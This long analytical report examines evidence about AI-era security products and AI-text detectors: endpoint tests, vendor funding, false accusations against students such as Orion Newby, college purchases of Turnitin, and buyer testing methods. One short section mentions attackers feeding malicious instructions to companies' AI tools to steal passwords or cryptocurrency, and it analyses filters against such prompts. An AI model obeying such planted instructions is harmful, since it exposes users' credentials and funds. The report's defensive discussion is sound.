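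AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) comes closer to the break-ins that vendors warn about. Testers staged 50 attacks against each of 12 products. Unless the product stopped it, each attack moved from the first computer to the rest of the network and then stole or destroyed data.

All 12 products automatically stopped all 50 attacks at some point, so every vendor could have advertised a 100% success rate, but two products failed the certification. One of these, "Vendor A", stopped only 37 attacks on the first computer and let three reach the final stage. On the first computer, Bitdefender stopped all 50 attacks and the other certified products stopped between 43 and 49. The blocking needs no analyst, so it supports Hutchins's point that defenders already had fast tools.

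AV-Comparatives also estimated what false alarms would cost a company with 5,000 computers over five years. ESET's product raised alarms on two or three harmless activities. Under the tester's formula, this adds $6.6 million, or $1,320 per computer, to the cost of a product with a list price of $152 per computer. The true cost could be far lower, because AV-Comparatives based the penalty on a 2015 estimate of what false alarms cost companies and treated two such alarms as five times as costly as one.

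The same report shows that a tester can overstate the case for buying protection too. AV-Comparatives writes that if a successful attack would cost a company about $5 million, spending even $2 million on security makes financial sense. That comparison leaves out the likelihood of a successful attack. If the likelihood is 5% a year, a product that stopped every attack would save an average of about $1.25 million over five years, which is less than the $2 million spent.

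### Who pays for the tests

A test is fully independent if the people who design, run and pay for it have no stake in the product's sales. AV-Comparatives meets this standard only in part. According to its *Funding* page, vendors can enter its public tests for free, but they may pay for feedback and for the right to use its logos. It also receives public money, including from the European Union. The company says on an older page, *Fee structure*, that fees do not influence results. But a logo is worth more to a vendor that did well, so AV-Comparatives has some reason to score products generously.

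AV-Comparatives also lets vendors hide failure. The two products that missed certification in 2025 appear only as Vendor A and Vendor B. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed the 2026 version. For another test, AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) lists nine products that passed and none that failed. A buyer can't tell whether a product missing from that list failed or never entered.

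A new test by SE Labs, a testing company in London, may provide a better comparison. The company began attacking products in July 2026 for the program, called PIVOT, and expects to publish results in January 2027. Participants include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Poireault reports that analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. Testers can also benefit from alarm about AI, and SE Labs' chief executive mentioned "machine-speed threats" when promoting the program.

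The 2025 tests and the spring 2026 results compare whole products with one another. They provide good independent evidence that many vendors' products block familiar attacks. They don't compare AI analysts with human ones, or show whether AI defenses stop AI-run attacks that other defenses miss, so they provide no evidence that only AI can stop an AI attacker.

### Filters for AI systems

Some AI security products screen what goes into the customer's own AI to protect it from malicious instructions, which are a real danger. CrowdStrike says attackers fed such instructions to legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organizations, in some cases to steal passwords or cryptocurrency.

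These filters face the same base-rate problem as intrusion alarms, since nearly everything people send to a company's AI is harmless. If staff send 100,000 prompts a day and ten are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of malicious prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would block nine malicious prompts and about 1,000 harmless ones. For even half of the blocked prompts to be malicious, the filter would have to wrongly block no more than about one harmless prompt in 11,000.

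A filter's advertised catch rate is harder to trust than its false positive rate, because results on a fixed set of test attacks tend not to hold against attackers who adapt. Employees asking ordinary questions aren't trying to set off the filter, so a company can estimate the false positive rate fairly well from its own past prompts.

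## False accusations and the case against judging people by a detector's score

A filter that wrongly blocks a harmless prompt costs an employee a few minutes, but a university that wrongly decides a student cheated may expel him. Some critics therefore think that a score should never decide a case against a person, however accurate the detector is. They argue that the accused can't inspect or challenge the score, that writing which resembles AI text isn't proof of misconduct, and that even a small error rate harms many people when schools check hundreds of thousands of essays. Better detectors would harm far fewer people, but their scores would be no easier to challenge.

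### Orion Newby and Adelphi University

In the fall of 2024 Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history paper on Christianity and Islam. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. According to court filings described by Newsday, Turnitin had rated the essay 100% AI-generated, and the professor thought it lacked the voice of Newby "or any college student". Newby's mother said he has language and auditory processing disorders. Newby said he had worked on the paper with a tutor from Adelphi's support program for students with disabilities.

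Newby ran the essay through two other detectors, and both called it human-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer ruled against him anyway and then rejected his appeal. The university sent Newby to a plagiarism workshop, and a second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion. In January 2026, state judge Randy Sue Marber ordered Adelphi to clear his record, calling its finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have usually been reluctant to overturn such decisions.

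Some accounts seem to overstate the ruling. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat. Plagiarism Today writes that the judge found the allegations "completely false", but Newsday attributes those words to Newby. The specific faults Newsday reports from the ruling are that the officer ignored the two other detectors and decided both the case and the appeal. A judge does not have to establish who wrote an essay to find that a university had no good reason to punish the student.

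The judge didn't reject detectors as evidence, since she faulted the officer for ignoring two of them. How much their results should have counted depends on how good they were. Suppose that the essay was as likely as not to be AI-written before anyone checked it, and that Turnitin catches 85% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Its flag alone would raise the chance that AI wrote the essay to about 99%. If the other two detectors each miss 10% of AI essays and clear 99% of human ones, their results bring the chance back down to about 46%. If they each miss half of AI essays, it only falls to about 96%. (This assumes that the three detectors err independently, and that the student didn't try ten detectors and submit the two best results.)

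According to Adelphi, the professor also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of grading, so the score didn't decide the case alone. But Newby says in his lawsuit that his disabilities and tutoring influenced the style of the essay, which the university considered "too advanced" for a first-year student, Newsday reported. If so, the same style could have misled both the professor and Turnitin.

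Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on the case. Most students ordered to attend a workshop would probably go and hope to avoid a second accusation, so the number of findings courts overturn is a poor guide to how many are wrong.

### Arguing with a score

A plagiarism checker shows the suspicious passage beside its source, so the teacher and the student can both judge whether it was copied. Turnitin's AI score comes with no source to compare, and Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* lists this among its objections. Plagiarism expert Jonathan Bailey calls AI detectors "black boxes" for this reason in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*.

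Repeating the check seldom helps. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer describes being accused of using AI for part of an old blog post because Pangram had labeled the passage 100% AI-written with high confidence. He ran the check himself and got the same result. He says no language model writes or edits anything he publishes, but he knew other people would not take his word for it.

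A second test that disagrees with the first can be just as hard to interpret. A study that used Pangram identified AI writing in three opinion pieces in the Wall Street Journal. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* reports that when the newspaper's James Taranto ran the articles through Pangram's website, one that the researchers' database called "mixed" came back as 100% human, and one that it called "AI" came back as 44% AI. Taranto thought this was enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram, which goes too far because the researchers may have used another version of the detector or of the text. But a writer with conflicting results has no way to tell which one to believe.

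An opaque test can still be good evidence if people know how often it is wrong. Suppose 10% of essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written essays. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be wrong, and few human witnesses are that reliable. The University at Buffalo decides misconduct cases by the preponderance of the evidence, so a charge must be more likely true than false. On probability alone, this detector's flag would easily meet that standard. Yet Buffalo requires instructors to have additional evidence, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*.

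Buffalo's rule makes sense if a high probability isn't enough to convict someone. In the policy program that Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants had probably broken the ban on AI-written essays. Any given applicant was therefore more likely than not to have broken it, but rejecting someone for that reason would be unfair, because the figure isn't based on evidence specific to that person. A detector's score is better evidence because it depends on the applicant's own words. But the detector's error rate is an average over many writers, and it may be much higher for someone with an unusual style.

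A school could estimate a detector's false positive rate for a particular student by running it on essays she wrote under supervision. If it flagged several, the accusation against her would look weak. But even if it flagged none of 20 essays, the rate could still be as high as about 14%, and few students have written 20 supervised essays.

### AI-like writing that breaks no rule

Detectors respond to writing habits that people share with AI. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that frequent em dashes, ideas grouped in threes and the word "delve" can all contribute to a flag, although detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece. Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter who believes she lost a book proposal because of a flag, now avoids certain words and constructions, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that inconsistency will look human.

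McGraw could not appeal, as Adelphi promised its students they could, and she let the matter drop because the job was minor. Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, thinks detectors could help busy editors who check the findings, but that an editor with suspicions should reject a story without accusing its author. This protects the author's reputation, but someone whose honest work set off a detector may get an ordinary rejection and never learn why.

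Even a correct flag may not prove misconduct, because the rules are often unclear. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 American teenagers, 35% did not know or did not understand their school's rules on AI, and 28% said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) describes another survey, in which only 45% of students thought getting direct homework answers from AI was cheating.

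A student who has AI polish her own essay may break one teacher's rule but not another's. To punish her, a school has to show that she broke a rule she could reasonably have known about, and a detector's score can't show this.

### Small error rates and large universities

Vanderbilt University made the best-known calculation of the harm in August 2023, when it switched off Turnitin's detector. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, before the detector existed. *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) calculates that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The calculation is sound for 2022 because people wrote nearly all student papers that year. But it counts flags, and a teacher who investigates a flag may not accuse the student.

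Washington State University did a similar calculation when it canceled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Bill Davis, a vice provost, explained the decision to instructors in a memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). Turnitin had analyzed 148,547 assessments in the fall of 2024, and 1% of that is 1,485. This is an estimate of false positives based on an assumed error rate, not a count. It is slightly too high even if the rate is right, because students must have used AI to write some of those assessments.

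Washington State would have had far fewer false flags with a better detector, about 15 at Pangram's claimed rate of one in 10,000. The public tests are also consistent with a rate seven times higher, which would mean about 100. So the argument from scale is strong against a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays, but much weaker against the best detectors.

The risk to a single student adds up over a degree. An honest student who submits 40 papers to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 0.4% if the rate is one in 10,000. Both figures assume that every honest student faces the same risk on every paper. In practice, false flags probably cluster on people whose writing style the detector misclassifies, so fewer students get one, but those who do may get several. A university that punishes second offenses more harshly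 could expel a student because of repeated false flags with the same cause.

### What surveys of accusations can show

In a 2024 survey, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, asked American teenagers whether a teacher had ever wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated. About 10% said yes. The figure was 20% for Black teens, 10% for Latino teens and 7% for white teens, as Klein (2024) reported in Education Week.

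Nobody checked whether the flags were wrong, and some teenagers who had used AI may have denied it in the survey as well as to their teacher. Still, the 10% figure is plausible. If teachers checked ten essays from each student, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of essays would flag about 10% of honest students at least once. So the survey doesn't contradict Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of less than 1%, although people often quote figures like this as proof that detectors hardly work.

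The difference between Black and white teens is probably not due to chance. Semafor's *Black teenagers twice as likely to be falsely accused of using AI* (2024) reports a sample of 1,045 teenagers and their parents. If about 140 of the teens were Black, sampling error alone could put the true figure for Black teens anywhere from 13% to 27%, still well above 7%.

The cause is much less certain. The software may wrongly flag Black students' writing more often, or teachers may suspect these students more. Even if the software is equally accurate for every group, a group whose essays teachers check twice as often will get about twice as many false flags. Hashemzadeh, writing for the University of Southern California, reports that Taylor McGee of Christopher Newport University has a grant for a two-year study of how teachers judge Black students' work.

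Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) surveyed 806 American teachers for *Hand in Hand*, a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). More than a third said that a student at their school had lost credit for proven cheating with AI. Fewer than a fifth knew of an accusation that nobody could prove or that turned out to be false. These answers can't show what share of accusations are wrong, because a teacher gives the same answer whether the school had one such case or 50. The question also groups students whose guilt the school couldn't prove with students who proved their innocence.

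Some of the harm falls on students whom nobody has accused. ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) describes interviews by researchers at Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving in which students said they had held back their best work for fear of a false accusation. Interviews can't show how common this is, but it is perverse that students who did nothing wrong hand in worse writing as a result.

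### What universities have done

Other universities have dropped Turnitin's detector for similar reasons. Oregon State University disabled it in September 2023 after several months of testing, and its *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* cites the frequency of false positives. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using it in September 2025. Davis names six universities that bar it from misconduct cases, including Michigan State and the University of California, Berkeley.

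The number of universities that have dropped detectors makes the evidence against detectors look stronger than it is. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) relies partly on studies from 2023, when detectors were much worse. Davis opens the memo by saying that the cancellation brings Washington State into line with other universities. Grigg argued that buyers who can't judge a product copy one another, and buyers who give one up may do the same. Price also played a part at San Francisco State, which lost the detector in June 2024 because Turnitin ended the free trial and began to charge extra for it, according to Alvarado's *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability* (2024).

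According to Washington State's records, 33% of the cases about AI that reached its hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector's result. Some of those students may have used AI. The university already refused to punish anyone on a detector's result alone, but instructors kept bringing such cases, so students still faced accusations and hearings. Davis writes that students were increasingly distressed and angry about accusations based on false positives.

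Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* objects that the university dropped its Turnitin AI detector in the middle of a semester with very little warning. Instructors who lose an official detector still have to grade essays they find suspicious, and some may paste them into a free detector. Davis warns that this could violate students' privacy and intellectual property rights.

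Schools that keep a detector increasingly say they use it only to start a conversation. Broward County in Florida, one of the largest American school districts, takes this position in NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Turnitin itself tells schools not to use its score as the sole basis for action against a student.

### Whether teachers do better without a detector

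Defenders of detectors reply that teachers without one still suspect students, and are sometimes wrong. Davis concedes that even experts at recognizing AI text can have a false positive rate of 4% or more, which is higher than the rate Turnitin claims. Ordinary readers are probably worse. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a deaf woman named Campbell who defended herself on Reddit about a dozen times in five months against accusations of using AI. The commenters who accused her seldom gave a reason.

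CDT's *The Shortcomings of Generative AI Detection* (2023) argues that teachers' belief in widespread cheating "appears to be largely unfounded". Among teachers who said their students had used generative AI for school, 40% thought that students had used it to write and submit a paper, but only 19% of students who had used generative AI said they had done so.

The comparison doesn't support this, because a teacher has many students. If 19% of students who use AI submit papers written by it, a teacher with 25 such students has more than a 99% chance of having at least one who did. By that measure, far more than 40% of teachers should have said yes, so the teachers may have suspected too little.

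A detector has one advantage over a teacher: it applies the same test to every essay, without information about who wrote it. The school loses much of this advantage if teachers choose which essays to check. Checking every essay is fairer but produces more false flags, so it makes sense only with a very low false positive rate and a careful procedure for handling flagged essays.

### Cheating that goes unpunished

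Honest students also lose when a school ignores cheating, and the problem is probably growing. In a British survey cited by Do, the share of undergraduates who put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Nearly 60% of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that students at their school often use chatbots to cheat (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*). That figure describes what teenagers believe about their classmates, so it may be too high.

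Detectors have also exposed AI use that readers would want to know about. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) credits Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal and with revealing AI use at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

This is a good argument against doing nothing, but a school can also make cheating harder. Some professors have gone back to pencil and paper in class, and Davis urges instructors to redesign their assessments so that parts of them are secure. The redesign takes time, and many part-time instructors earn about $2,000 per class and have seen their workloads rise sharply, according to a representative of American professors quoted in Newsday. Most states have published guidance on AI for schools, but *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) found that few include concrete ways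 to prevent or detect cheating.

### A score as the start of an inquiry

Do's position, that a score "can justify a closer look, never a verdict", is a reasonable compromise if the closer look produces new evidence. In the earlier example, a school's detector flags 90 AI-written essays and 9 human ones. Suppose the school asks all 99 students to explain their essays aloud, and 95% of the honest students but only 30% of the others do so convincingly. If the school punishes only those who fail, it punishes 63 students who used AI and, on average, fewer than one who didn't. It also drops the cases against the other 27 who used AI. Punishing all 99 on the score alone would catch those 27 but also punish nine honest students.

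Whether catching more cheating justifies more false accusations depends on the penalty. A school might accept wrongly asking a few students to rewrite an essay, but it is unlikely to accept wrongly expelling a few.

The method fails if the examiner has already made up his mind. A teacher who has seen "100% AI" may take every hesitation as a sign of guilt, so it would be better for the interviewer not to have seen the score. Some honest students will also explain themselves badly. A student with a language disorder, as in Newby's case, might have much less than a 95% chance of passing. Drafts and version history are fairer evidence for such students, although anyone who writes in a program that saves no history will have little to show.

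### Genuine recordings dismissed as fakes

Wrongly calling a real photograph or recording fake can also harm people. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally at an airport in Detroit. Other photographs and videos from the rally showed the same crowd. Trump could make the claim without a detector because his audience knew AI could produce such a picture. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend". It grows as people come to believe that fakes are everywhere, so inflated claims about deepfakes help people who want to deny real evidence.

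Deepfake detectors can make such denials more convincing. Suppose five detectors each wrongly flag 4% of genuine images, about the rate of the most accurate commercial image model in Chandra and colleagues' test. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a given genuine photograph is nearly one in five. Someone who wants to discredit the photograph can publish that result and leave out the other four. The risk is greater for video, because the products tested so far have tended to flag genuine videos more often than genuine images.

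A presidential campaign accused of faking an image can point to plenty of witnesses and other cameras. Someone who was the only person to film an assault has much less evidence, perhaps only the original file on her phone and her own testimony. She is much like a student who has no drafts to show that she wrote her essay, except that the person calling her recording a fake may be the one it incriminates.

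## How buyers can test the products and the claims

For less than $50 in fees and some staff time, a school can measure how often a detector wrongly flags its students' writing. Yet an investigation in California found that colleges kept renewing one company's software year after year despite its known faults.

### How California colleges bought Turnitin

In 2025 the news organization CalMatters collected purchasing records from about 60 Californian institutions. It found more than $15 million in Turnitin purchases at 57 of them, according to its main story, republished by Undark as *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors*. The state's total must be much higher, because California has 149 public colleges and universities, and most campuses released only three to seven years of records.

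The California State University system spent over $1.1 million on Turnitin in 2025, but only $163,000 of that was for the AI detector. Most of the money went to plagiarism checking, which Turnitin sold long before ChatGPT. Colleges that already had Turnitin could add the detector cheaply, without looking for a new supplier.

Turnitin charged very different prices for the same product. In 2021–22 the City University of New York paid $1.79 per student, UC Berkeley paid $2.11, Cal State Long Beach paid $3.03, and a division of UC Irvine paid $6.50, according to The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism*. Michel Davidoff, who used to help buy technology for Cal State, said small colleges with little name recognition get the worst deals. Buying as a group doesn't always get colleges a lower price. California's community colleges negotiate through a league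 with over four times as many members as Cal State, but they pay more per student.

In 2025 Turnitin offered Cal State campuses its AI detector for 48 cents per student on top of the plagiarism checker, and only six accepted. It then cut the extra charge to 41 cents if Cal State bought the detector for the whole system, and that purchase extended it to 16 more campuses. The Markup's account of the negotiations covers demand and price but doesn't mention error rates.

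Once a college connects Turnitin to its online coursework system, Turnitin scans every assignment by default. Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, a professor at College of the Canyons, had largely stopped using Turnitin but began checking its reports again when they appeared beside her students' papers. An AI detector's flags are also less reliable when it scans every essay than when it checks only suspicious ones, because a smaller share of the essays are AI-written.

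Some Turnitin renewals may be reasonable, since many teachers want the software and may find its plagiarism checker worth the price. But administrators who defended their institutions' licenses told CalMatters that they don't use Turnitin in their own courses. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo spent $171,000 on it in four years, then canceled because too few teachers used it.

Buyers can also wrongly assume that they have no choice. In 2025 the University of Ulster awarded Turnitin a contract without competition, saying there were "no reasonable alternatives". That may be true of plagiarism checking, where Turnitin has an archive of 1.9 billion student papers, but an AI detector doesn't need to search such an archive. The University of Waterloo made a different mistake. When it dropped Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025, it said that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text,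 but Jabarian and Imas published a test that same month in which several did.

### Setting a policy cap

A policy cap is the highest false positive rate that a buyer will accept. The buyer sets the cap, finds the threshold at which each detector meets it, and then compares how much AI text each detector misses at that threshold. Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains this method, which Jabarian and Imas proposed. It lets buyers compare detectors even though a score of 0.5 means different things on different detectors.

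They applied several caps to their 1,992 human texts. The ranges show how much AI text each detector missed, depending on which of four models wrote it.

| Cap | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–3% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1–2% | 7–51% | 100% |

GPTZero missed every AI text at the stricter caps on false positives because no useful threshold met them. About 14 human texts (0.7%) still scored above 0.9, and GPTZero could get below that rate only by flagging nothing. However, GPTZero says that the researchers read the wrong field in its API, and that its detector beat Pangram when the company reran the test. If GPTZero is right about the field, the 100% miss rate reflects a mistake in the test. A buyer can avoid such disputes by asking each seller in advance which output to use.

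The bottom row is also less strict than it looks. Pangram and Originality.ai each had one false flag in 1,992 texts, a rate of 0.05%, which is five times the cap. The study set these thresholds, like its other tuned thresholds, using the same texts it tested on, so a buyer should choose the threshold with one set of texts and check it with another.

The right cap on a detector's false positive rate depends on how many times the school will check each student and what it does with a flag. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.5% gives an honest student an 18% chance of at least one false flag over 40 papers. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a cap of about 0.025%. A school that only asks flagged students for their drafts could accept a higher cap than one that opens a misconduct case.

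### Testing on the buyer's own material

The best test uses the kind of text that the school will check. Isley and colleagues did this with admissions essays that a program had received before ChatGPT's release, and a college with old coursework on its servers can do the same. Colleges may be the only ones able to test some products. Turnitin declined to let journalists test its service, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, but its customers already have access.

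A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the cap, the number of false flags that will fail the product, and whether a "mixed" verdict counts as a flag. For Isley and colleagues, counting mixed verdicts and accepting low-confidence ones raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay about tenfold.
2. Collect human texts from before November 2022, one per student, on similar subjects and of similar length to current work. Remove names and headings.
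3. Have current AI models write texts for the same assignments. Some should come from a plain prompt, some should imitate a student's old essays, and some should go through a humanizer.
4. Add human texts that an AI has edited in ways the school allows. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that Gemini had merely polished, so a detector can pass on untouched essays and still be useless for enforcing a rule that permits polishing.
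5. Shuffle and number the files so that whoever records the results doesn't know which are human. This matters because someone has to decide what to do with failed uploads and unclear verdicts.
6. Record the date and the detector's version, and repeat the test after each update. Epoch AI warns that makers can update detectors without notice.

The buyer should save some old essays for later tests, because the seller may train the next version of its detector on those used in the first test. Originality.ai's *Terms And Conditions* (2026) allow the company to use scanned texts to improve its detector unless the customer opts out. A clause in the University of Ottawa's *Data Usage Rights* (2025) bars Turnitin from training its AI detector on submissions that the customer keeps in a private repository. A university with that clause could use a private repository for its test.

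The fees are small. At the prices that Jabarian and Imas list, checking 600 texts of about 460 words would cost about $14 with Pangram, $25 with Originality.ai and $34 with GPTZero. The staff time needed to find the essays and remove personal details would probably cost far more.

A bank can test a deepfake detector by recording consenting employees, cloning their voices, and playing the real and fake recordings over ordinary phone lines. Buyers need to stage attacks to test how well a security product protects them. SentinelOne's *Master Subscription Agreement* gives customers up to 30 days to evaluate its products. A month without incidents is even weaker evidence of protection than a year without them, but the trial can still measure false alarms if the buyer uses the settings it intends to keep.

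### How many texts a test needs

By the rule of three, a buyer needs to test about 600 human texts with no false flags to show with 95% confidence that a detector falsely flags at most 0.5% of human texts. The 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources* would be too few.

But a rule that allows no mistakes will reject some good products. A detector that wrongly flags one text in 1,000 is five times better than the cap requires, yet it has a 45% chance of flagging at least one of the 600. A larger test can allow a few false flags without accepting more bad detectors:

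| False flags allowed | Human texts needed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 93% |

In every row, a detector with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing. The buyer has to choose a row before the test, because the 5% no longer holds if a detector fails with 600 texts and the buyer keeps adding more until it passes.

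Stricter caps quickly become impractical to test. To show that a detector meets the 0.025% cap that would protect students over a whole degree, a college would need about 12,000 human texts without a false flag, and few colleges could collect that many from different students.

### Putting a price on errors

A policy cap limits false accusations, but it doesn't show whether catching more AI text is worth a few more of them. For that, a buyer can estimate the total cost of a detector's errors:

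*N* × [(1 − *b*) × *f* × cost of a false flag + *b* × *m* × cost of a miss],

where *N* is the number of items checked, *b* the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate.

The result depends heavily on whose losses the buyer counts. Suppose a university uses Originality.ai to check 10,000 essays, 10% of them written by AI. Jabarian and Imas found that, averaged over the four models, a strict setting wrongly flagged 0.55% of human texts and missed 10% of AI texts. A more sensitive setting wrongly flagged 4.8% of human texts and missed 0.3% of AI texts.

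Suppose each false flag takes $20 of a teacher's time to investigate, and the university values catching an AI-written essay at $200. With these figures, the sensitive setting is better. But if one false flag in 20 leads to a wrongful penalty that costs the student $5,000, for example because she has to repeat a course, each false flag also costs students $250 on average.

| Setting | False flags | Misses | Cost to the university | Cost including harm to students |
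|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 102 | $21,400 | $33,900 |
| Sensitive | 428 | 3 | $9,200 | $116,200 |

The strict setting is the better choice once a false flag costs more than about $52 in total. The dollar values are invented, and a university might reasonably choose others, but leaving the student out of the calculation counts the harm to her as zero.

Jabarian and Imas offer a simpler measure, the fee for each AI text caught, and Pangram is the cheapest of the three commercial detectors by that measure. However, the measure doesn't count false flags. Fees also matter little here, since checking all 10,000 essays would cost a few hundred dollars with any of the three, much less than the cost of the errors in the table.

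An inflated threat claim can change which setting a buyer chooses. With the same weights on false flags and missed cases, the sensitive setting becomes the better choice once more than about 37% of essays are AI-written. A seller who persuades a university that half its students' essays come from AI therefore gives it a reason to accept more false flags. A policy cap on the false-flag rate guards against this because it doesn't depend on how many essays are AI-written. It also reflects the view that catching several students who used AI doesn't make up for wrongly punishing one who didn't.

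### Questions to ask about a threat claim

Buyers can't run a test to find out how many attacks used AI last year, but four questions would have exposed most of the bad figures:

- **What did the seller count?** The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks counted every attack by gangs with an "AI" label.
- **Out of how many?** A large rise in phishing emails may only mean that the company scanned more email.
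- **Who did the counting?** A survey of security chiefs measures what they believe.
- **Did anyone show that AI played a part in each case?** Nobody had done so for the 31% of breaches that journalists attributed to AI.

The same questions apply to a more recent claim. Turnitin (2026) announced that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% when it launched its detector in April 2023. Turnitin measured this with its own detector, as it did in 2023, but if the detector's false positive rate is below 1%, most of the 15% must have been flagged correctly.

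The fivefold rise is less certain, because Turnitin used the original version of its detector for the first figure and the latest version for the second. If the original caught half of such essays and the latest catches 90%, the true share rose from 6% to about 17%, which is less than threefold. Turnitin could settle this by running the latest version on a sample of essays from 2023, and a university negotiating a contract could ask it to.

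A company buying a security product can ask the vendor how many of its customers of similar size had a serious break-in last year, and in how many of those cases investigators found evidence that the attackers used AI. A large vendor should be able to answer at least the first part, and one that can't probably doesn't know how well its product works.

### What contracts allow

Even a buyer who runs a good test may not be allowed to share the results. Originality.ai's *Terms And Conditions* forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the company's written consent. CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions* also prohibit publishing performance data, although customers may compare products for their own use. Companies could therefore each have to pay for the same test because they could not share their results.

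Sellers have good reason to worry that a badly run test can unfairly harm them. GPTZero's complaint about the wrong API field is an example. A fair compromise would give the seller a month to examine the results and write a reply, but no power to stop publication.

Customers also get little back when a product fails. Originality.ai doesn't refund completed scans unless the law or a separate agreement requires it. CrowdStrike promises that its products will work as its documentation describes, and if one doesn't, it offers a repair, a workaround or a refund for the unused part of the subscription. It doesn't guarantee that its products will find every threat, and it generally limits its liability to the fees for the product. Under that limit, a company that pays $50,000 and loses $2 million in an attack could recover at most $50,000, and probably nothing if the product missed the intruder.

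A seller may refuse full liability even if its product is good. In the earlier payment model, a customer faces a 5% chance each year of a $2 million attack, and a product that prevents half of the expected losses is worth $50,000 a year. The other half also comes to $50,000 a year, so a seller that covered it would pay out, on average, everything it could charge, even if the product worked as promised. The seller also can't control whether customers install updates or ignore alarms.

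Narrower promises are more realistic. CrowdStrike offers a separate limited warranty with one service, Falcon Complete, and this is some evidence against Grigg's view that security sellers can't price warranties. The maker of a text detector could promise a maximum false positive rate on the buyer's own old essays, because the maker can measure that rate before signing.

Such a promise has to be in the signed contract. Under Originality.ai's terms, a signed agreement takes priority if the company's documents conflict, and marketing pages come last. A buyer who chose the product for an advertised error rate should therefore have that rate written into the order, along with the right to cancel if a later version fails the same test.

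Text detector companies also try to leave responsibility for false accusations with the customer. Originality.ai forbids customers to penalize anyone solely because of a detector's score. This rule protects students if schools obey it and helps protect the company if they don't. Writer's *AI content detector disclaimer* (2024) states more bluntly, "We aren't responsible for any harm caused by our products."

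Terms can change after the buyer has signed. SentinelOne reserves the right to amend its agreement at its sole discretion, and treats continued use as acceptance. Arcadia University piloted Turnitin's AI detector, then dropped it in June 2026 on its lawyers' advice because new terms gave Turnitin a permanent license to use student papers in developing products.

A university that starts testing its AI detector several months before the subscription renewal date can consult its teachers and give them time to prepare. Washington State University canceled its detector in the middle of a semester because the subscription was up for renewal then, according to its Faculty Senate.

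### Buyers too small to run a full test

A small college can still rule out the worst detectors by testing them on 30 old, human-written essays. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of human writing has only about a 4% chance of getting through all 30 without a mistake. Any mistake is a good reason not to buy the product, though a perfect result proves little because the sample is so small.

When nobody knows which recent essays were written with AI, a college can run two detectors on them and count how often they disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) did this with 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labeled as AI-written and half as human. GPTZero labeled 118 of them differently. At least one detector must be wrong about each of those, so the two detectors' average error rate on this sample was at least 5.9%. Agreement is less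 informative, because both detectors can make the same mistake.

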